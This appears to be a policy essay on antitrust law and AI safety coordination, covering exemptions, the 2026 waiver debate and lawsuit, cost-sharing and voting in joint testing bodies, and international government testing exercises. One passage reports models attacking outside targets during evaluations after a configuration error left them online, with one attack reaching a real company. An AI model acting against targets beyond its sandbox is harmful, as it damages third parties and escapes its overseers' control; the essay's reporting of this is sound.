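Unions and farm cooperatives do many things that section 1 of the Sherman Act would otherwise forbid. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Act to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott of a factory's hats. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 6 of that Act states that human labour is not a commodity and that antitrust law does not forbid unions or farmers' mutual-aid groups. Courts read this protection narrowly, and Congress strengthened it for unions in 1932. Workers can now agree on the wages they will accept and can strike together.

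The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers process and market their products jointly and agree on prices. A cooperative must operate for its members' benefit and handle no more produce from non-members than from members. It must also either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8% a year. The agriculture secretary can act against a cooperative that raises prices unduly. Courts apply the term "farmer" strictly. In *National Broiler Marketing Association* (1978), a group of chicken companies lost the Act's protection because some of them paid others to raise all their chickens.

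Congress was mainly worried about large numbers of weak sellers facing a few strong buyers. That concern barely applies to AI developers, which are few in number and include some of the richest companies in the world. They sell neither their own labour nor farm products, and officials cannot stretch the existing exemptions to cover them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission set out how it understood the labour exemption, and Mondaq cites that statement to argue that an agency can interpret an exemption but cannot create one.

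AI developers lack the dairy farmers' exemption from competition law, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. Dairy cooperatives charged almost 9% above the minimum price of milk partly because their members could lawfully set a price together. AI developers that did the same would risk a criminal investigation.

### Partial shelters for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of a 1984 law, reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge a genuine research venture by the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of its agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act covers joint testing, but it excludes agreements to exchange prices or restrict sales unless the research reasonably requires them. In 2004, Congress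 extended some of this protection to standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but not to the companies that take part in them.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter saying whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds courts, states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. Still, a letter approving a joint test would show other developers what they could safely copy.

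In 2014 the two agencies published a joint statement on cyber threats. According to Mondaq, they considered properly designed sharing of technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further the next year and exempted such sharing, though the law has an expiry date. The 2014 statement would be a good template for sharing jailbreaks, but it offers no assurance that companies can safely discuss when to release a model.

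The agencies also had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until 2024, which recognised that it often benefits consumers (Felstead, 2025). An article in Lawfare proposes that they restore and update those guidelines to make clear that courts should judge good-faith safety research case by case. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024, well before the current dispute.

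Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. A separate regulation automatically exempts many research agreements, though competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Standards bodies are safest when participation is open and nobody has to follow the standard. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Developers that agreed not to make their models safer than a set level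 would take a similar risk, and so might those that agreed to limit how fast their models improve.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

The 2026 dispute began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then for coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually for an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Holland & Knight say the coordination could go beyond tests to include limits on the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

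A company doesn't need a waiver to give evaluators access, because it can do so without its rivals' agreement. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei acknowledged that coordination between companies does raise a legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate between them or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

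Others have described the request as much broader. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted rival labs to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might not protect an agreement reached through them, so companies that wanted an enforceable slowdown would need the broader exemption.

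Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. OpenAI had little reason to wait if those discussions were about testing and security, but it was taking a considerable legal risk if they were about delaying models.

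Current and former antitrust officials mostly opposed an exemption, according to Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any lab that had concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, replied that AI companies had no exemption from existing laws, which she considered sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

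They agree even though Khan and Kanter served a Democratic administration and Ferguson and Woodward a Republican one. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

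*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Noerr-Pennington rule would probably defeat such an objection.

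Proving an agreement may be the plaintiffs' hardest task. Musk replied "Dario is right" to the essay, and Outlook India judged that neither he nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan. Executives can share an opinion without promising one another anything. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of talks helps the plaintiffs more, but he spoke of working together on safety and mentioned no agreed timetable. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers got worse products as a result, while major AI companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

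The case was still at an early stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI had tried to split its part of the case from the other defendants' and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the claims. That ruling did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

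Even if the case fails, it may make developers more cautious. Courts sometimes allow evidence of lobbying to show a company's purpose, even though the lobbying itself is lawful. A lawyer who reads the complaint might therefore advise a client to apply quietly for a business review letter rather than ask publicly for a waiver.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can point out that guidance leaves companies exposed to lawsuits. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop subscribers from suing, and *Buist* shows that they will. Triple damages could be enormous for a product with many millions of users. Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit may deter useful cooperation even if the companies would eventually win. He had also warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated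 and verified pause in development.

Opponents reply that companies have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help Anthropic and other established companies and hurt newcomers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' answers to the question in November. Most opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. One suggested quick replies to requests for business review letters. Another argued that courts should not weigh lost competition against safety, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and courts might soon weigh other social goals the same way. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or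 guidance. The Chamber published only selected answers and gave no count, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different activities. Kanter is probably right that developers need no exemption to share tests or threat reports, and clear guidance would remove most of the remaining doubt. But developers that want to slow down together would need a law allowing them to. Guidance would not be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue, and the companies could not easily defend the agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous.

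Instead of passing an exemption, Congress could set safety conditions for every frontier developer. Each company would then have to slow down, without any agreement among the companies. Amodei wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to pace development because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. In his second essay on the subject, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Regulation would also let public officials choose the pace, instead of leaving the choice to the companies that profit from it, as an exemption would. The best argument for an exemption is that companies could agree on a temporary pause much faster than Congress could write safety rules, although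 Congress would have to pass the exemption too.

### The influence that remains lawful

Under current law, developers can work together to make a deal more valuable to the other side, but they can rarely threaten to withhold their products together. They may pool research, share warnings and offer insurers comparable test results. They may also run a certification seal with fair procedures, although a fair seal gives them little power over rivals. None of these activities leaves the other side worse off if there is no deal.

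The limit matters most when developers are substitutes, because their gain from bargaining jointly depends on a credible threat to refuse together. Developers that are complements lose nothing, since they do better in separate deals. The law therefore removes much of the gain from joint bargaining over supply but leaves safety commitments largely unaffected, because developers are more likely to be complements there.

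Joint lobbying is the main exception, because it lets developers jointly seek terms that they may not obtain by boycott. A law that limited reviews to 20 days would help every member, and competitors are free to campaign for it together. Their opponents may lobby too, and Meta and Nvidia have already lobbied against Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

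## How inequality among members changes the bargain

AI developers differ widely in size, and a joint testing body is worth more to some than to others. A company with hundreds of millions of users loses more from a safety scandal than a start-up with fifty business customers, and it can also afford better tests of its own. These differences affect who pays for a joint body and who controls it. They also help explain why some developers see the leading companies' plans as a threat.

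### Why the largest member may pay for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If an organisation's work benefits a whole group, each member would rather let the others pay. In a very large group, nobody gains enough to pay voluntarily, which is why states collect taxes and unions want compulsory membership. A small group can do better, especially if one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost itself. The others can then free ride. *Economics of Alliances* (Shimizu, 2015) notes that economists call this the exploitation hypothesis, because the small members exploit the large one.

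Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO. They had been assigned to find an argument that would persuade America's allies to spend more on defence. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that their superiors were very disappointed to learn that the allies were spending about as much as one should expect.

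The model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence and both benefit from whatever either of them buys. Suppose that alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis would buy 3. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys 10, which is more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on more defence. Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, and together they buy less than would be best for both.

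Among 14 of NATO's 15 members in the mid-1960s, those with larger total incomes tended to spend a larger share on defence (the fifteenth, Iceland, had no armed forces). The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, Britain 7%, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States accounted for 60% of the 14 members' combined income and about 71% of their defence spending. The rank correlation between total income and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

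Portugal is an exception to the pattern. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest defence share, at 7.7%, because it was also trying to hold on to its colonies. Without Portugal the correlation rises to 0.73. America also had interests outside Europe, so its total overstates what it paid for the common defence. In a later model of the alliance, Weber attributes members' success or failure in meeting the target of 2% of national income partly to their historical place in the alliance's hierarchy, a factor that has little to do with Olson's argument.

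Free riding also weakens when members are frightened enough. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as America added increasing strength to the same side. A serious AI incident might likewise get small developers to contribute for a while.

A leading developer that builds and publishes a good test for biological weapons risks is in Big Atlantis's position. It is also somewhat like Portugal, since it learns about its own model and can design the test to suit the way it works. A leader that pays most of a testing body's costs may therefore be getting more in return than the other members can see.

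### How unequal members might split the bill

Members could agree in advance to share the cost, but Zeckhauser argues that unequal members find this much harder than equal ones. He imagines four farmers, each with four sheep, on a common pasture that can feed only 12. They will probably settle on three sheep each, because nobody can make a good case for having more than the others. If instead one farmer has three sheep, another has six, a third has a larger breed and the fourth has an elephant, each can find a principle that spares his own animals, and they never agree. Developers could similarly argue over whether to divide costs by revenue, computing power, number of models or number of users.

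Suppose a testing body costs 40 and is worth 60, 25, 10 and 5 to labs A, B, C and D. Its total value is 100, so it is well worth having.

| Way of paying | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| In proportion to benefit | 24 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

With no agreement, A pays the whole 40, because it still gains 20 and no other lab would pay that much alone. If the labs split the cost equally, D would leave, since it would pay 10 for something worth 5. C would gain nothing by staying.

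The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint gain according to what each member adds. Each lab's share is the average amount it adds to the group's gain across every order in which the labs could join. In half of the orders B arrives after A and adds 25. In the other half B arrives before A and adds nothing, because B, C and D together value the body at exactly what it costs. B's share of the gain is therefore 12.5, so it pays the other 12.5 of its benefit of 25. C and D also pay half of their benefit. A pays the remaining 20, a third of its benefit, because there is no gain without it.

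A would lose some of this advantage if another lab could take its place. If the body were worth 50 to B, either A or B could pay for it alone. Under the Shapley value, A and B would then pay 17.5 each, although A would still benefit more than B. The leading AI developers are probably closer to this case, since several of them could afford a testing body.

The calculation assumes that labs that don't pay get nothing. If the body publishes its tests, the three smaller labs get benefits worth 40 for free, and A can hardly threaten to stop paying, because everyone knows it would lose 20. A therefore saves money only if the body can keep its work from outsiders, even though the tests would prevent more harm if everyone used them.

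### Why votes are not the same as power

Members that pay more usually want more votes, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave its six members weighted votes in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could never decide the outcome, because the other members' votes in favour always added up to an even number and so could never total 11.

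Luxembourg had almost 6% of the votes, but its vote could never decide the result. It would have mattered only if the countries in favour had exactly 11 votes without it, which was impossible because all the others had even numbers of votes.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured each member's power by taking every possible order in which members could join a coalition and counting how often that member turns it from losing to winning. By this measure the three large countries had 23.3% of the power each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had 15% each, more than their 11.8% shares of the votes. The measure treats every order as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. These figures also apply only to proposals from the European Commission. Other proposals also needed at least four countries to vote in favour, and Luxembourg could be the fourth.

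A testing body could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose the four labs pay fees of 20, 12.5, 5 and 2.5, have votes in proportion to their fees, and need more than half of the 40 votes to pass anything. A needs only one other lab to win, and the other three together can't win without it. A has 75% of the power by Shapley and Shubik's measure, and the others have about 8% each. B pays five times as much as D but has no more influence, so it would have good reason to complain.

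One vote for each lab would create the opposite problem, because B, C and D could together decide how much A paid. A would refuse to join unless the rules limited its fee. A double test, like Michigan's for growers' associations, would be a reasonable compromise. If a decision needed support from most of the members and from those contributing most of the money, neither the leader nor the smaller labs could impose it on the others.

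### When differences of interest matter more than size

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that member-owned companies last longest where members have similar interests. Partners in a law firm usually do similar work, and farm cooperatives tend to handle one crop or a few related ones. When members want different things, they spend more time arguing, and the majority may choose policies that harm the minority more than they benefit the majority. Investors own most large companies partly because nearly all investors want profit.

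Hansmann's claim rests mainly on which kinds of company are common, so it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as that a business with one product is easier to run. But the claim fits the successful safety bodies fairly well. The nuclear operators in INPO ran similar plants, and the brewers and factory owners who founded the first TÜV all wanted to prevent boiler explosions.

Members can differ greatly in size and still have similar interests. A dairy farmer with 50 cows and one with 5,000 both want a high price for milk. They may quarrel over the cost of collecting it, because a cooperative that charges everyone the same rate makes large farms near the factory subsidise small, remote ones. The cooperative can settle this by charging less for large collections. It would have much more trouble if half its members wanted to buy milk rather than sell it.

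AI developers often differ in this more serious way. Some keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Developers that sell access can watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model, but no one can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A rule that requires developers to monitor how people use their models might be easy for the first group to follow, but the second could not follow it at all, so lower fees would not resolve their disagreement.

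### How a standard can raise rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a compulsory test adds $1 a month to a leading developer's cost per subscriber and $5 to a small rival's. The rival raises its price, which lets the leader raise its own by $2. If few subscribers leave, the leader makes more money. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the leader to lose money first, and it works even if the rival stays in business. The large coal companies in the *Pennington* case allegedly had the same aim when they asked for a minimum wage.

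Much of the cost of safety testing doesn't depend on how many subscribers a developer has, so smaller developers bear a higher cost per subscriber. A $5 million test costs five cents per subscriber for a developer with 100 million subscribers, but $50 for one with 100,000. This fixed cost affects prices less directly than a per-subscriber cost would, but it can keep new companies out of the market.

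Unclear law has a similar effect. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the American competition agencies that complex or ambiguous rules weigh most on small companies, since even an investigation into lawful conduct can be extremely expensive. It argued that a start-up's only rational choice may be to give up a useful collaboration. a16z has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its argument is plausible. If only Google and its peers can afford the lawyers, uncertainty about antitrust law will keep smaller developers out of joint testing even when the membership rules admit them.

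A testing body can also lower rivals' costs, for example by letting a small developer use a $5 million test for almost nothing instead of having to meet the same requirement alone. Whether the leaders are using safety to hurt competitors depends a good deal on who can use the tests, at what price, and whether the body accepts a cheaper method that works equally well. A strict standard may be both necessary for safety and profitable for the companies that wrote it, so evidence that the leaders would benefit isn't enough to condemn it.

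### Cohere's charge that the leaders are a cartel

Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and an antitrust waiver, Gomez published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accused a few dominant companies of using fear to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else, and called the result "a cartel by any other name". He agreed that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them.

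Gomez gave two historical examples. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules, so it officially recognized three rating agencies but published no criteria by which others could qualify. By his account, 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In his second example, the European Community exempted carmakers from some competition rules in 1985. The carmakers had argued that they needed control over who sold and repaired their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

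The credit rating agencies show the risk of official recognition, since the SEC created the barrier that protected them from competition. But more competition might not have produced better ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the quality of the two largest agencies' ratings fell as a third, Fitch, took more of the market. More rivals give an agency a stronger reason to please its clients, and the same would be true of AI testers that developers chose and paid.

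The word "cartel" normally means an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output. It fairly describes the leaders' plans for a coordinated slowdown, which would limit output whatever its purpose and which developers would need permission to carry out. It fits their plans for a shared testing method much less well.

Gomez also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticised and might lose customers under rules that they found easy to meet. In a speech on 15 September, he said that solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation, but two weeks later Trump signed the White House accord, which relies on it.

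Cohere has since made safety commitments alongside some of the same companies. In November it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The ten companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and develop common technical standards. Six governments also signed, and others can still join. Gomez evidently objects less to joint commitments than to a process that the largest American companies control.

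### Meta and the open-weight developers

Meta can easily afford any test that Google can, so the cost of compliance doesn't explain why it has resisted the leaders' plans. Mark Zuckerberg replied to Amodei that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to develop its models safely by itself. He pointed out that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

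Zuckerberg in effect argues that safety is not a common good in Olson's sense. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he expects trust to become one of the main things that distinguish one AI agent from another. Customers won't want an agent that ignores their instructions, and companies face liability for harm. A developer that makes its agent more reliable would then benefit from the improvement itself and wouldn't need a joint body.

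This argument is convincing for harms to customers. If an agent books the wrong flight or leaks its user's emails, the user can switch to another company. The argument is much less convincing when a customer uses a model to attack someone else. The victim never chose the model, the attacker won't complain about it, and a court may struggle to establish which developer should pay.

Meta takes part in some joint work. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and in February 2026 it became a premier sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), which writes security standards and whose other premier sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Zuckerberg also supports outside evaluators but wants a larger and more varied group. Meta seems willing to share security practices as long as other companies don't get a say in when it releases its models.

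Open-weight developers have more to fear from a standard. If customers or governments came to expect a seal that required continuous monitoring, an open-weight model might never qualify, however well it did in tests. 李 reports concern in the industry that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little part in writing the standards. Most of them would probably be exempt from its first round of tests, but the exemption would not give them a say in setting rules that might apply to them later.

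The large developers are not united against open-weight models. In July 2026, many of the biggest names in AI signed a letter from Jensen Huang of Nvidia supporting them (Nichols 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Cohere signed it, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to support open-weight models because people who run their own models need chips.

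### Thresholds, open membership and graded fees

One answer supporters give to the charge that joint standards would crush small companies is that those companies could be exempt. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework that would cover only companies that make very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill kept those limits, Anthropic and its largest rivals would have to pay for outside reviews while small companies paid nothing, so it would be hard to describe the bill as an attack on start-ups.

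A threshold based on money can miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. A threshold based on what a model can do fits the danger better but is harder to apply, because someone has to test every model to find out whether it needs further testing. Giving every model a cheap first test, and an expensive second one only if it does worryingly well, would reduce this problem. The leaders could still set the threshold just below a rival's next model, so someone else should choose it.

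Open membership would give smaller companies a voice. The Coalition for Secure AI has more than 40 partner organisations and also welcomes technical contributors and researchers who are not sponsors. But if everyone can vote, a large company could recruit voters to get its way, as American steel companies did when they recruited 230 people to vote down plastic tubes. Large developers have thousands of employees and many business partners they could enrol. Limiting each company and its affiliates to one vote would help, but the body would still have to decide how to count investors such as Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic.

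Graded fees are the easiest reform. Michigan's apple growers paid their association 2% of sales, so a small orchard paid little. A testing body could charge developers a percentage of their AI revenue and let the smallest use its tests for free. In the four-lab example, fees proportional to benefit would leave every lab better off. Lab A would pay 24, which is 4 more than under the Shapley value but 16 less than if it paid for everything.

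These reforms deal better with cost than with control. A small developer may pay nothing, attend every meeting and still have as little influence as Luxembourg, especially if the leaders also supply the experts. Independent directors could protect it from unfair treatment, but they would also limit the benefits the leaders get from funding the body. Leaders have less reason to pay for a body the more it does to reassure outsiders. They might still pay if outsiders' support made governments and insurers more willing to accept the body's results.

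### Whether smaller developers could manage without the leaders

The Open Secure AI Alliance has tried to organise without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that plan the Standards Authority. It began with about two dozen members on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

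Its first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would let organisations confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and identify recurring failures. Nvidia, Hugging Face and three security and software companies led the drafting, and the alliance asked for public comments in August.

The alliance has powerful supporters, including Nvidia, which is one of its leaders, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have contributed software. It shows that a group can attract many members without the best-known AI developers, but its size is weak evidence of its influence. Many members would probably have joined for the free security advice whether or not the alliance could change anyone's terms.

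The leaders' absence seriously limits what the alliance can learn. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's systems. Victims could report what they saw, but only the developer knows what the model was doing and why. A government that wants to prevent such incidents therefore needs the leaders' records, which reports from other companies cannot replace.

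Smaller developers are in a better position to bargain with the leaders than with governments. In the four-lab example, B, C and D gain nothing by founding their own body, because it would cost them as much as it was worth. If better software cut the cost of a body to 30, they could run one without A and gain 10 between them, while A could run its own and gain 30. A single body for all four would produce a gain of 70, which is 30 more than two separate ones. Under Nash's rule, each side gets half of that extra 30, so the three smaller labs end up with 10 plus 15, or 25. They would have got 20 if they had been unable to organise without A, so being able to form a rival body gains them 5 even if they never form it.

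They can make that alternative more credible by including customers. BlackRock, Capital One and Visa belong to the alliance, and large companies like these buy AI from several suppliers. If they required every supplier to report incidents through SAFE, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have a commercial reason to take part. The hospitals that got discounts on antibiotics got them because they could refuse to buy a particular drug, and large AI customers can often switch suppliers in the same way. Each customer would have to choose its suppliers independently, because an agreement to boycott suppliers that stayed out would be legally risky.

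A small developer can also have a lot of influence if it is about to publish a dangerous open-weight model and the leaders have already accepted safeguards. A government might offer it a lot to cooperate, or threaten it with a ban. The developer would have this influence on its own and would gain little by sharing it with a hundred harmless developers.

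## Governments that test together

Most governments are in a similar position to the smaller developers. A middle power is a country or bloc with a large market or useful expertise but no leading frontier developer of its own. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such governments must deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Several run testing institutes, which have cooperated since 2024. Britain's institute has had the best access to new models outside the United States, so it will have little reason to bargain jointly unless the group can get it better terms than it gets alone.

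### A network without powers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

The network cannot order developers to hand over models or members to accept each other's results. Most middle powers have little legal power over developers at home either. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 middle-power jurisdictions up to the end of July 2026 and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. The EU was the only jurisdiction that had imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

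The network has made more progress on methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice document, which members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document advises outside evaluators on how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, get a model to perform at its best and keep results comparable. Some members also published their own advice. France's institute suggested that evaluators with little time first ask what decision a test will inform. Canada's argued for being open about methods but withholding material that could help attackers.

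None of this settles what a developer must show testers, or how early. There is no public record of the network negotiating access to a model for its members as a group. It would be in a weak position to try, because its members include the United States, the government most able to block foreign access.

### Three joint exercises

The network ran its first joint test in San Francisco in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In the second test, in Paris in February 2025, nine members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages to check whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of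 Industry, 2025). Anyone could download all three models, so the institutes didn't need to bargain for them.

The network presented its third exercise, on AI agents, in Vancouver in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. In the first, which Singapore led, members gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The models' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%. In an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the highest rate was about 99%. The models were slightly safer in English overall, but not in every category.

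The testers also used two other models as automatic graders and compared their judgments with those of human graders. The models disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

In the second strand, which Britain led, three members ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings. One model's accuracy fell as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other's hardly changed. Letting the models produce twice as much text added almost no successes. The models ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

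These exercises gave members testing work that would have been expensive to do alone. Kenya and France wrote new tasks, and institutes translated tasks into their own languages and checked the answers. But the network did not name the models in the third exercise, and it treated the results mainly as lessons about method, so a government could hardly use them to demand changes from a particular developer. The United States is also not on the participant lists for the second and third exercises. The network has shown that most of its members can share work, but it has not tried to get access that a developer was unwilling to give.

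### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models show how members fared on their own. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic restricted it to chosen organisations. Twelve American technology companies formed the core group, and about 40 other organisations got access. Governments had reason to want the model too, since it could help them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

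The British institute published its assessment on the Monday after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model.

After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Months of argument followed over what kind of access ENISA would get and how much, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

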